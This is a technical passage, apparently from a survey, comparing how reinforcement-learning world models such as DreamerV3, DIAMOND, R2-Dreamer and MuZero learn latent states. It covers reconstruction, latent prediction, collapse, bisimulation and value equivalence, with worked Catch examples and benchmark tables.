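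Suppose a new ball can appear in any of the 20 columns with equal probability. The dynamics predictor's best prediction gives each column a probability of 1/20, while the encoder identifies the ball's column from the screen, so the divergence is ln 20, about 3. On later screens the dynamics predictor can use the memory to predict the ball's position, and the divergence can fall to nearly zero. The ball's initial direction adds only ln 2, about 0.7. If nothing else on the screen is unpredictable, the divergence stays below the threshold of 1, both terms are constant, and the encoder isn't penalized for recording the direction. Hafner and colleagues set this threshold because the model could otherwise settle on codes that are trivial to predict but contain too little information about the screen.

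The DreamerV3 paper also reports that earlier models needed a large weight on L_rep for complex 3D scenes, to remove unnecessary detail, and a small one for games with a static background, where a single pixel may matter. The threshold and the weight of 0.1 let DreamerV3 use the same settings for both.

### What a pixel loss keeps

To find out which part of the loss shapes the latent state, Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on 14 tasks and, in separate runs, stopped either the reconstruction or the reward and value predictions from influencing that state. Performance relied mainly on the reconstruction, so the information DreamerV3 keeps depends largely on what helps it reconstruct the screen image.

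A small object contributes little to the reconstruction loss. Suppose Catch is played on a screen of 300 squares, in rows of 20. The ball is 1 unit brighter than the average sky, and the brightness of the whole sky varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the latent state omits the sky's brightness, the decoder has to draw the average sky, and the expected squared error over the screen is 299 × 0.1² ≈ 3. If the latent state instead omits the ball's column but keeps its row, the decoder minimizes the expected error by making every square in that row 1/20 brighter than the sky. The error is then (19/20)² + 19 × (1/20)² = 0.95. An encoder with room for one more number therefore reduces the loss about three times as much by recording the sky's brightness as by recording the ball's column, even though the sky's brightness has no bearing on where the paddle should go.

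Large areas that change, such as moving clouds or the view from a moving camera, can take capacity away from the ball in this way, especially when the latent state is small. An unchanging background would not, because the decoder can store it in its weights. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that with a pixel loss, large irrelevant regions dominate the learning signal, so the model uses its capacity on them and may fail to represent a small object that the task depends on.

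Van der Pol, Kipf and colleagues (2020), in *Plannable Approximations to MDP Homomorphisms*, tested agents on a task in which most of the picture is irrelevant. The agent has to shift an image of a piece of clothing to a target position. There are 49 positions, and the type of clothing doesn't matter. Two agents that learned latent states by reconstruction needed 60 and 56 steps on average, while an agent trained without reconstruction needed 5. In another task, the agent had to pick up a key and carry it to a corner of an otherwise empty room. The better of the two reconstruction agents took 13 steps, and the agent without reconstruction took 9. Van der Pol and colleagues suggest that reconstruction did better in the second task than in the first because the most visible features also mattered for the task.

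A latent state that predicts every screen perfectly may still not be enough for choosing good actions if rewards are not visible on the screen. In the corridor game, the left chest gave a reward of 1 and the right chest 0.1. If the two rooms and their chests look identical, a model can represent both rooms with the same latent state and still predict every later screen correctly. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, states the general proposition that a state sufficient for predicting observations need not be sufficient for control. DreamerV3's reward predictor provides some protection against merging the rooms, because it cannot predict both chests' rewards correctly from one latent state.

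### Detail lost in discrete codes

The number of codes also limits what a latent state can hold. IRIS, an Atari agent, converts each image into a set of discrete codes and predicts the next set from the previous ones. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso, Jelley et al., 2024) compares IRIS with the agent it introduces, DIAMOND, which predicts the next image directly and has no separate latent state in its dynamics model. DIAMOND starts from random noise and removes it in three steps, guided by recent images and actions.

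The number of steps matters because a single step trained on squared error produces the average of the possible images, like the model of Catch whose ball falls straight down. In the game Boxing, one step gave a blurred opponent, because the opponent's next move was uncertain, but a sharp picture of the player, because the model received the player's actions as input. With several steps, the model produced one possible outcome instead of an average.

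Alonso and colleagues trained IRIS and DIAMOND on the same recorded frames from expert play and examined the sequences each model generated. In the IRIS sequences for Asterix, an enemy became a reward, then an enemy, then a reward again over four frames. The bricks and score in Breakout and the small reward dots in Road Runner also changed inconsistently. They found none of these inconsistencies in the DIAMOND sequences. Such errors involve only a few pixels, but a policy trained on them may learn to approach enemies.

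They then trained DIAMOND on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game, and compared its scores with those reported for other agents. The mean scores below are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1. The interquartile mean leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. All the agents except DIAMOND use discrete codes.

| | IRIS | DreamerV3 | STORM | DIAMOND |
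|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 854 | 932 | 1,028 | 3,699 |
| Breakout | 84 | 31 | 16 | 133 |
| Road Runner | 9,615 | 15,565 | 17,564 | 20,673 |
| Bank Heist | 53 | 649 | 641 | 20 |
| Demon Attack | 2,034 | 303 | 165 | 288 |
| Mean, 26 games | 1.05 | 1.10 | 1.27 | 1.46 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Alonso and colleagues think that better visual detail probably explains DIAMOND's higher scores, since the part of the agent that learns the policy is similar in IRIS and DIAMOND. DIAMOND runs its network only 3 times per frame, compared with 16 for IRIS, so more computation does not explain the difference. However, Asterix, Breakout and Road Runner account for only about a third of DIAMOND's lead over IRIS in the mean score, and DIAMOND scored lower than IRIS in 8 of the 26 games. Its interquartile mean was level with STORM's. The results are stronger evidence that predicting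 images helps in some games, where a few pixels distinguish a reward from an enemy, than that it helps in general.

Dreamer 4 combines image reconstruction with latent prediction. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) first train an encoder and decoder on video. The encoder's output is continuous instead of discrete. They hide up to 90% of an image's patches and train the decoder to restore the full image, using squared error plus a loss that compares images by perceptual similarity. They then freeze the encoder and train the dynamics model to predict the encoder's latent states by removing noise, much as DIAMOND does with images.

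Dreamer 4 learns to predict rewards after its encoder is frozen, so reward learning cannot recover any detail that reconstruction failed to preserve. In DreamerV3, a reward that depends on a lost detail produces an error that can still change the encoder. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap partly compensate by using more latent tokens per frame. Increasing the number from 64 to 256 reduced a standard measure of video error from 91 to 57, but also reduced speed from 29 to 21 frames per second.

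Dreamer 4 learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without practising in the game. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of 1,000 test episodes, compared with 11% for an agent built on a pretrained vision-language model, and found a diamond in 0.7%. A person playing inside the learned model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. In the learned model, inventory items, which occupy little of the screen, were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

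### Predicting the next latent state

An agent can avoid drawing images altogether. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write the loss that many such agents share as

‖f̂(z, a) − z′‖² + λΩ,

where z is the latent state that the encoder computes now, z′ is the one it computes after action a, and f̂ is the dynamics model. The first term measures violations of their first condition for a faithful model, that predicting from an encoded state should agree with taking the real step and encoding the result. Ω stands for whatever additional training signal the agent uses, and λ for its weight.

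The additional signal is necessary because the first term is exactly zero if the encoder gives every screen the same latent state and the dynamics model predicts no change. Researchers call this collapse. In a milder form, the encoder keeps all the information but shrinks its outputs; dividing them all by ten reduces the loss a hundredfold.

Van der Pol and colleagues trained an agent to fetch a key using this loss and reward prediction, without a term to prevent collapse. The agent took 83 steps on average, with a limit of 100. With the term added, it took fewer than 9.

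Apart from the risk of collapse, latent prediction favours features that are predictable rather than features that cover a large area of the image. If the sky in Catch flickers at random, including it in the latent state makes the next latent state harder to predict, so the loss favours dropping it. Clouds that drift steadily are easy to predict, so the loss does not favour removing them. The loss can also lead the encoder to drop information that the agent needs. The column where a new ball appears is unpredictable, so an encoder could lower the loss by leaving it out, although the agent cannot play without it.

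### Preventing collapse

EfficientZero combines a learned latent model with tree search. Its consistency loss trains each predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next screen. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) groups this design, and that of the later agent TD-MPC2, with SimSiam, an image-learning method that relies on a predictor network and a stop-gradient. The stop-gradient applies to the encoding of the next screen, so training moves the prediction towards that encoding but not the reverse.

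A game with a single number shows why this can help. Let the state s have mean 0 and variance 1, and let its next value s′ have the same mean and variance and a correlation of 0.8 with s. The encoder multiplies the state by w, and the dynamics model multiplies the result by p. Half the average squared error is

½w²(p² − 1.6p + 1).

The expression in brackets is never less than 0.36, so ordinary training always shrinks w and the encoder collapses. With a stop-gradient on the target ws′, the slope with respect to w becomes wp(p − 0.8). This is zero at p = 0.8, the best setting for the dynamics model, so the encoder stops shrinking once the dynamics model reaches that setting. If p is higher, w still shrinks. The constant encoder, w = 0, also still has zero loss. A stop-gradient therefore removes the pressure towards collapse only while the dynamics model stays near its best setting as the encoder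 changes. Hauri and Zenke rely on this condition in their agent and train the predictors with a higher learning rate to meet it.

Contrastive losses directly rule out the constant encoder by pushing the predicted latent state away from the encodings of other, randomly chosen states. Van der Pol and colleagues use the term max(0, 1 − d), where d is half the squared distance between the prediction and one of these encodings. A constant encoder makes every d zero, so each comparison adds a penalty of 1. When a reward loss was added, one comparison state per prediction was enough to learn the key task. Without it, the agent needed 74 steps on average with one comparison state and 9 with three.

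The choice of comparison states affects what the encoder keeps. Van der Pol and colleagues take them from the same trajectory as the prediction, so a feature that stays constant throughout, such as the colour of the sky in one round of Catch, does not help to tell the states apart, but drifting clouds would. Random sampling can also pick two bisimilar states, which the loss then separates even though the agent could have merged them.

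Regularisation avoids comparison states by placing requirements on the latent states as a group. R2-Dreamer, which replaces DreamerV3's decoder, is an example. Morihira and colleagues compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ, across a batch of recorded steps, between the i-th number of the projected latent state and the j-th number of the image embedding, the encoder network's first summary of the screen. Their loss is

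Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ².

The first sum requires corresponding numbers to vary together, which constant numbers cannot do. The second discourages different numbers from carrying the same information, as they would if ten of them all stored the ball's column. This loss compares the latent state with the current screen instead of the next one. The model learns to predict over time through the KL terms, which R2-Dreamer keeps from DreamerV3.

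LeWM, a more recent design, also uses a regulariser and depends on it more heavily, because it trains with neither reconstruction nor reward. It first learns to predict its own latent states, and a planner then uses the model for a particular task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider place it among the joint-embedding predictive architectures, a family of models that predict in latent space instead of pixel space. Because LeWM trains without reward, one model can serve several tasks, but no training signal separates details that matter to a task, such as a ball, from those that don't, such as clouds.

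TD-MPC2 adds reward and value losses to latent prediction. A constant encoder cannot predict different rewards for different screens, so these losses discourage collapse and encourage the encoder to keep the distinctions that matter for the task. They help less while rewards are rare. For example, if an agent has never caught a ball, a constant latent state is enough to predict all of its recorded rewards perfectly.

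According to Morihira and colleagues, TD-MPC2 and the other leading agents without a decoder also use random shifts of the image. These agents train on slightly altered copies of each screen, so the latent state depends less on the alterations. This method assumes the alterations are harmless, but Morihira and colleagues point out that a shift can remove a small object, and that altering colours is harmful when colour matters. In Catch, shifting the screen one column to the right removes any ball in column 20.

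### Training towards bisimulation

Some methods aim to learn a latent state that approximates a bisimulation, which groups states that give the same rewards and have the same chances of reaching each group. DeepMDP does this with two losses, which *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) restates and extends. The reward loss L_R is the average difference between the real reward and the reward the model predicts from the latent state. The transition loss L_P is the average distance between the distribution over next latent states that the dynamics model predicts and the one obtained by taking the real step and encoding the result. This distance is defined as in the bisimulation metric, but measured in the latent space.

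Small losses guarantee accurate values. Let D be the largest error in the model's values under a given policy, take the largest L_R and L_P over all states and actions instead of the averages, and let K be the most that the model's value can change per unit of distance in the latent space. One step of prediction contributes an error of at most L_R from the reward and γK L_P from landing in the wrong place. As in the bound for merged states, dividing this one-step error by 1 − γ accounts for all later steps:

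D ≤ (L_R + γK L_P)/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9, K = 1, L_R = 0.01 and L_P = 0.02, the values are accurate to within 0.28. Dividing every latent state by ten makes L_P ten times smaller and K ten times larger, so the bound does not change. A small transition loss is therefore weak evidence that the values are accurate unless something limits K.

An agent usually cannot check every state, so it measures the average losses over the states its own policy visits, and the guarantee covers the average value error over those states. Suppose an agent plays repeated rounds of Catch, each lasting 14 steps, and catches one ball in 20. If its encoder collapses and its model always predicts a reward of 0, L_P is 0 and L_R is 1/(20 × 14) = 0.0036, so the average value error is guaranteed to be at most 0.036. This guarantee is correct because the policy earns so little that predicting zero is close to the truth,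 but the latent state is useless for learning to play better.

Delgrange and colleagues use these losses to learn a discrete latent model of an already trained policy's environment, along with a simplified version of the policy, so that existing verification tools can check properties such as whether the agent reaches a failure state. Their model's codes can also carry too little information, which they counter by replaying selected recorded experience more often.

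Deep bisimulation for control trains the distances between latent states directly. For a pair of recorded screens, the target distance follows the bisimulation metric and equals the difference in reward plus γ times the distance between the predicted distributions over next latent states. Two screens of Catch that differ only in their clouds have the same rewards and the same relevant futures, so their target distance is 0. The encoder therefore has to drop the clouds even if they are perfectly predictable. An encoder trained by latent prediction could keep them, and one trained by reconstruction probably would.

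Sparse rewards are a more serious problem for this loss than for the others. If every recorded reward is 0, each latent distance has to equal γ times the distance one step later. The largest distance between any two latent states, M, must then satisfy M ≤ γM, which is possible only if M is 0. The collapsed encoder is therefore the only exact solution until the agent finds a reward, whereas the latent-prediction loss has many others. Even after the agent finds one, distant rewards have a small effect. With γ = 0.9, two positions in Catch with 14 steps left, only one of which still allows a catch, are 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.25 apart, compared with 1 for two such positions just before the ball lands. If the reward were 100 steps away, the distance would be about 0.00003.

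Experiments by van der Pol and colleagues fit this analysis, although they tested a variant of DeepMDP's losses rather than the pairwise distance. In a version of CartPole that gave a reward only at the goal, the variant kept the pole up for an average of 39 steps, compared with 166 to 186 steps with their contrastive term. They suggest that sparse reward may explain the collapse in the key task, where the agent also received a small penalty for every step. They also note that in DeepMDP's own experiments, its losses were enough when rewards were informative, but more complex tasks also required a pixel reconstruction loss.

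### Recent comparisons of the training signals

Three Dreamer-style agents from 2026 have no decoder. R2-Dreamer matched strong existing agents on average across 20 simulated control tasks and 50 robot-arm tasks, and trained 1.59 times as fast as DreamerV3. Morihira and colleagues also tested it on tasks with small objects, including one target at a third of its usual size. They report substantial gains, as expected from the argument that pixel losses give small objects little weight. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) describes NE-Dreamer, which predicts the encoder's output for the next screen. It improved on memory and navigation tasks in 3D rooms and matched strong agents on the control tasks. Ablations suggest that the gains come from predicting the next step instead of the current one, and from the network that processes the sequence.

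The third agent, Dreamer-CDP, provides the most detailed comparison. Its encoder first computes a continuous summary of each screen. A predictor then estimates the next summary from the memory h, with a stop-gradient on the target. Hauri and Zenke tested it on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft whose score gives extra weight to rare achievements.

| Training signal | Crafter score |
|---|---|
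| Dreamer-CDP: predicts the next screen summary | 16.2 ± 2.1% |
| DreamerV3: reconstructs the screen | 14.5 ± 1.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP without reward gradients | 12.7 ± 1.6% |
| MuDreamer: predicts actions and values | 7.3 ± 2.6% |
| Dreamer-CDP without the two KL terms | 6.3 ± 1.9% |
| DreamerPro: compares altered copies of the screen | 4.7 ± 0.5% |
| Neither reconstruction nor summary prediction | 3.2 ± 1.2% |

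The difference between the first two rows is not statistically significant (p = 0.10), and Dreamer-CDP collected less total reward than DreamerV3, 9.8 against 11.7. The figures for DreamerV3 and DreamerPro come from earlier publications, so small differences in setup may also affect the results. The table does show that latent prediction can replace reconstruction on this game, which previous Dreamer variants without a decoder had not achieved. The ranking may differ on other tasks. MuDreamer did poorly on Crafter, but Hauri and Zenke report that it had outperformed Dreamer in control tasks with natural backgrounds. R2-Dreamer and Dreamer-CDP both modify DreamerV3, and neither was compared with Dreamer 4, so it is unclear whether a model the size of Dreamer 4 would do as well without reconstruction.

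The last row is relevant to collapse because that agent still had DreamerV3's KL terms, with their stop-gradients and threshold, and still learned to predict rewards, yet it did not learn a useful latent state on Crafter, where rewards are sparse. Predicting rewards did help once the agent also predicted the next summary, since blocking the reward predictor's influence on the latent state lowered the score from 16.2% to 12.7%.

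## Models trained only to predict reward, value and policy

A decoder and a latent-prediction loss can both make the latent state keep details that a planner never uses. MuZero, which runs tree search over latent states, uses neither. It trains its model to predict only what the search needs, which is the reward at each step, the value of each position and the policy. The latent state therefore doesn't have to record irrelevant details such as passing clouds, or resemble the game in any way beyond what these predictions require. Experiments have found that the model's predictions are most accurate for the style of play that produced the training data.

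### MuZero's three networks

| Network | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Representation, h | Recent observations | Latent state s⁰ |
| Dynamics, g | A latent state and an action | The next latent state and the reward |
| Prediction, f | A latent state | A policy and a value |

MuZero's representation network is an encoder. For Atari games, it takes the last 32 images, scaled to 96 × 96 pixels, and the 32 actions that led to them. It outputs a 6 × 6 grid with 256 numbers in each cell, or 9,216 in total. For Go, the grid is the size of the board, so the network uses 19 × 19 × 256 = 92,416 numbers to describe 361 points. The latent state can therefore be large, and if it loses information about a Go position, lack of space is not the reason.

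The model receives observations only at the start of a rollout, and its dynamics network is deterministic. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, uses the rules of the game throughout its search to compute the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of the game. MuZero uses the real game only to rule out illegal moves at the root. Deeper in the tree, it can try illegal moves or continue playing after checkmate. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games, and they train it to keep predicting the same value after a game has ended.

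### Search with a policy prior

MuZero uses a form of Monte Carlo tree search in which each pass, called a simulation, follows the actions with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c P(s, a) √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average value the search has found for the action so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability the prediction network gives to the action before any search. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows slowly with N(s).

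When a simulation reaches an untried action, the dynamics network computes the reward and next latent state, and the prediction network predicts a policy and value for that state. MuZero runs 50 simulations in Atari games, or 800 in board games, then picks an action at random, favouring those with the most visits.

The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. An untried action has a Q of 0, so its score is c P √N(s). If the prior gives it a probability of 2%, the score is about 0.18 after 50 simulations and 0.73 after 800. In an Atari game, where the search runs 50 simulations, it will never try this action if some other action keeps a Q above 0.18. During training, random noise in the prior at the root makes the search occasionally try such actions.

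### What the loss compares

To train the networks, MuZero picks a moment t from recorded play, encodes the observations up to that moment, and applies the dynamics network K times, using the actions that the agent really took. Schrittwieser and colleagues set K to 5. The loss is

L = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ) ] + λ‖θ‖², for k = 0 to K.

The quantities rₖ, vₖ and pₖ are the predicted reward, value and policy after k steps, and each ℓ measures the error against a target:

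- The reward target u is the reward that the agent received.
- The value target z is the final result in board games. In Atari games, it is the sum of the next ten rewards plus the search's own estimate of what follows, all discounted.
- The policy target π is the share of visits that each action received when the agent searched at that moment.

The last term keeps the network weights θ small. Board games with no rewards before the end omit the reward error.

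The loss has no term that compares a latent state with the board or the screen. In Catch, away from the side walls, a model could minimise this loss with a latent state that holds only two numbers: the number of steps left and the distance from the paddle to the column where the ball will land. Any encoding of those two numbers would work equally well if the other networks could decode it.

The loss does not compare latent states with each other, either. Suppose the ball drops from three rows up to two rows up. The dynamics network predicts one latent state for the new position, while the representation network produces a different one from the new screen. As long as both lead to the same rewards, values and policies, the difference does not increase the loss, although it violates Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's first condition for a faithful model. EfficientZero's consistency loss adds this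 comparison.

### Value equivalence

If a model need not match the game, some other standard has to define a correct model. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose one that depends on how the agent will use the model. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, let

T_π v(s) = E[ r + γv(s′) ],

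where π chooses the action in s. This is one step of the Bellman equation, with v in place of the true value of the next state. A model is value equivalent to the game, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, if it gives the same T_π v(s) as the game for every state, every policy in Π and every function in V.

Suppose an action in a game always leads to square Y, and a function v assigns 0 to square X, 0.5 to Y and 1 to Z. A model that predicts X or Z with equal probability is wrong every time, but it is value equivalent for v because the expected value of v is 0.5 under both the model and the game. A second function that is 1 at Y and 0 elsewhere rules the model out, because its expected value is 1 in the game and 0 under the model.

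Each added policy or function is another test, so it can only reduce the number of admissible models. If the sets contain all policies and all functions, only the exact model remains. Ruling out every other model takes many tests. A table of transition probabilities for Catch has 12,000 × 11,999 × 3 free entries, about 432 million. One policy paired with one function gives 12,000 equations, one per state. Three policies and 100 functions therefore give 3.6 million equations, under 1% of the number of unknowns.

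This freedom helps an agent that can only represent simple models. Grimm and colleagues collected data by random play in Four Rooms, a version of Catch and the cart-pole task. They then trained models of limited capacity, some to minimise a value-equivalence loss and others, as is usual, to maximise the likelihood of the observed transitions. Policies computed from the value-equivalent models did better in the real environment, and in Four Rooms and Catch the advantage was largest for the most restricted models. A likelihood loss spreads a model's capacity over all transitions, and Grimm and colleagues prove that it can fail to find an exactly value-equivalent model even when the agent can represent one.

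Those experiments placed stricter requirements on the model than MuZero's training does. The policy set contained one policy for each action, which always took that action, and Grimm and colleagues prove that such a set covers every possible policy. MuZero instead learns from the action sequences its own search chose.

### Proper value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the need to choose a set of functions. A model is properly value equivalent for a set of policies if each policy has the same value in the model as in the game, from every state:

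ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s) for every π in Π.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) links models trained only to predict reward, value and policy with Qπ-irrelevance. Under Qπ-irrelevance, merged states must agree on the value of each action for every policy considered.

The choice of policies affects whether the model is useful for planning. In Catch, if the set contains only the policy "always stay", a model in which "left" and "right" leave the paddle where it is gives this policy the right value from every state, because the policy never uses those actions. But the model is useless for planning because it predicts the same outcome for every action. Adding the policy "always right" rules the model out, because the model would wrongly predict that this policy catches the ball only when it lands in the paddle's current column.

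Adding every deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state, is enough for planning. Grimm and colleagues prove that the best policy in any model that passes this test is also optimal in the game. They also argue that no smaller set carries a general guarantee. If the set leaves out the only optimal policy, the model may assign it too low a value, and the planner will then choose a different one. Catch has 3¹²⁰⁰⁰ deterministic policies, a number with 5,726 digits, which is too many for an agent to check one at a time.

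Many different models can give the correct value for every policy. In a version of Four Rooms with some randomness, Grimm and colleagues sampled one such model and followed the optimal policy through it. The path contained many diagonal moves, which the game does not allow. These errors cancelled out, so the value of every policy was correct. A person watching the predicted path would probably conclude that the model was broken, although planning with it gives optimal play.

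### How much MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues also connect their theory to MuZero, using a simplified loss that leaves out the policy error, uses squared errors and treats the search's value estimates as equal to those of the value function. Assuming also that errors in the value function are not concentrated in rarely visited states, they prove that the squared error in proper value equivalence is at most a constant times the average loss. The result covers only the policy that collected the data. The error in proper value equivalence is the difference between that policy's true values and the estimates obtained by starting with its true value function and rolling the model forward K steps under the policy.

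With MuZero's Atari settings (γ = 0.997, five model steps and ten real rewards in the value target), the constant is at least about 4,760. An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the error is below about 7. The errors are also averages over the states that the policy visits. More importantly, the guarantee covers only one policy, while the planning theorem requires it for every deterministic policy.

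As a partial remedy, Grimm and colleagues stored earlier policies and their value functions, and trained the model to predict those values too. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game, this raised the median score by a small but significant amount over a MuZero that learned only from current play. They suggest that training on stored games from older policies, as many versions of MuZero do, may bring some of the same benefit.

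The loss may also constrain the model more than this proof implies. For Atari games, MuZero predicts a value as a set of weights on 601 bins instead of one number, and also predicts the probability of each action. Grimm and colleagues (2020) count each of these outputs as a function the model has to get right, and conjecture that this variety may explain why MuZero outperformed earlier agents of its kind.

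Chance events cause a separate problem. Suppose a coin toss leads to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1. A correct random model samples its own outcome, which differs from the recorded one half the time, so its squared error averages 0.5. A model that always predicts a state worth 0.5 has an average squared error of 0.25, so minimizing the loss favors it over the correct model. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that MuZero's loss and its relatives, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function, and proposes corrections. It also finds that a deterministic model can be sufficient for accurate values, as in the coin example, but that a corrected random model still has advantages.

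One such advantage appears when the policy changes. Suppose a prize worth 1 appears at random on the left or the right, and a well-trained agent always walks towards it. Every recorded move, left or right, then earned the prize. A deterministic model that starts its rollout before the prize appears learns that either move earns 1. This is correct for the agent's own policy, but a policy that always goes left earns 0.5 on average. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2022 extension of MuZero addresses randomness directly by placing a learned counterpart of a chance node between the agent's action and the next state.

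### Testing the model on other policies

He and colleagues tested how close trained MuZero models come to value equivalence. They chose games without chance or hidden information, which suit MuZero best: Cart Pole, a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander, and Atari Breakout. They trained 30 agents on each of the first two and 20 on Breakout (though their appendix lists only ten random seeds for it), and saved each agent at several points during training.

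| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Breakout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| Model steps per training example | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Length of the action sequences tested | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Planning horizon in the search test | 16 | 128 | 32 |

The latent state for Cart Pole had eight numbers, twice as many as are needed to describe the cart and the pole, so if the model failed there, it was not because the latent state was too small.

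The value prediction error for a sequence of h actions is the difference between the discounted rewards that the sequence really earns and those that the model predicts:

| (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹rₕ₋₁) − (u₀ + γu₁ + … + γʰ⁻¹uₕ₋₁) |

where r stands for the real rewards and u for the predicted ones. In Catch, with the ball three steps from a column that the paddle can just reach, "right, right, right" earns 0.9² × 1 = 0.81. A model that predicts a final reward of 0.6 instead of 1 has an error of 0.81 − 0.486 = 0.324. For a policy, He and colleagues average the difference over the sequences that the policy would produce and then take the absolute value. The measure leaves out MuZero's value estimates, so it isolates the representation and dynamics networks.

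He and colleagues first tested the policy that had collected the training data, for which the models should be most accurate. The error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily as the horizon lengthened. It was clearly visible at the horizons used in training, which were ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout. By the strict definition, the models were therefore not value equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

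They next took states from the agent's play and evaluated every possible action sequence of the lengths in the table, 256 per state in each game. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. The less likely a sequence was, the larger the error. This pattern held in all three games and at every stage of training. It seemed to become clearer later in training, possibly because the agent's choices had become less random and it tried fewer alternatives.

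No sensible player would choose most of those 256 sequences, so the result might not matter much for planning. In a third experiment, He and colleagues therefore used each saved model to evaluate the policies that the same agent had followed earlier and later in training. Every model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage of training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about later, better policies. An agent with such a model may search it thoroughly and still miss a better policy, because the model does not predict that it is better. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because few rewards can change within five steps. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors in all three games were much larger, but the overall pattern was the same.

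### What the policy prior does for the search

To test how these errors affect planning, He et al. ran tree search with the learned model and with the real game, using either MuZero's policy prior or a uniform prior, which gives every action the same probability. They also replaced the value estimates at the ends of branches with random play inside the model, so that a good value function could not make up for a bad model.

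With the uniform prior, searching the learned model helped somewhat in Cart Pole, though far less than searching the real game. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the policy prior, searching the learned model improved on the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but by much less than searching the real game did. It did not improve on the prior in Breakout.

He and colleagues suspected that the policy prior, besides saving time, might keep the search among actions whose outcomes the model predicts well, a benefit it does not provide in AlphaZero. They checked this in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps by measuring the model's errors along the paths explored with and without the prior. The search with the prior stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's errors were smaller. This direct check covers only one game early in training, but it agrees with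 the ranking of action sequences in all three games. It also fits the scoring rule, under which the search may never visit an action with a low prior.

The test with random play demands more of the model than MuZero's normal search does. In Lunar Lander, the test ran a model trained over 10 steps for up to 128 steps, along random actions, the kind it predicts worst. MuZero's search normally stops at a new state and uses the prediction network to estimate its value. With this search, He and colleagues' agents scored substantially better than with the policy prior alone, throughout training and in all three games. The comparison does not separate the model's contribution from that of the value estimates.

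### How much planning adds

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero's search by training versions that differed in where they used tree search. They used eight tasks: the Atari games Ms. Pacman and Hero, a small Pacman game with generated mazes, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9 × 9 board, and three simulated control tasks. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% is the score of full MuZero.

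| Use of tree search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None, only one-step predictions for learning | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute learning targets | 68.5% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and to choose actions at test time | 100% |

Search provided most of its benefit during training. Once an agent had learned from its searches, its policy network could play nearly as well without them. In another comparison, search at test time added 7.4 percentage points, but raising the number of simulations to 625 lowered the median score by 4.7 points compared with the normal setting. The exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a control task in which the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, where search at test time made a large difference.

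The searches used in training did not need to look far ahead, either. Trees only two steps deep produced reasonable policies even in Sokoban and Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues had similarly found that MuZero played Atari games well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network. They think the network has absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. When they trained a network of the same size on Ms. Pacman with Q-learning instead of MuZero's method, the agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

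Model inaccuracy explains at most part of the small gain at test time on these tasks. When Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents search with the real game in place of the learned model, the median improvement was only about two points. Ms. Pacman was an exception, where scores more than doubled, but the real game also revealed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. In another experiment, they trained MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well. This made the model slightly more accurate but did not change the overall results.

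Their results also show that the value function has the same weakness as the model. Scores collapsed with breadth-first search, which tries all actions equally without a policy prior, even when the search used the real game and the value function was the only learned part. In Sokoban, looking one step ahead at all five actions and taking the one with the highest value scored much worse than following the policy network. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value function is probably least accurate for actions that the agent rarely takes. Improving the dynamics network alone would not make an unguided search reliable.

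To test transfer, they trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then placed them in unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which performance dropped sharply. Searching with the real game helped somewhat more, but scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained directly on the new mazes.

### Good enough for its use, or unfit for anything new

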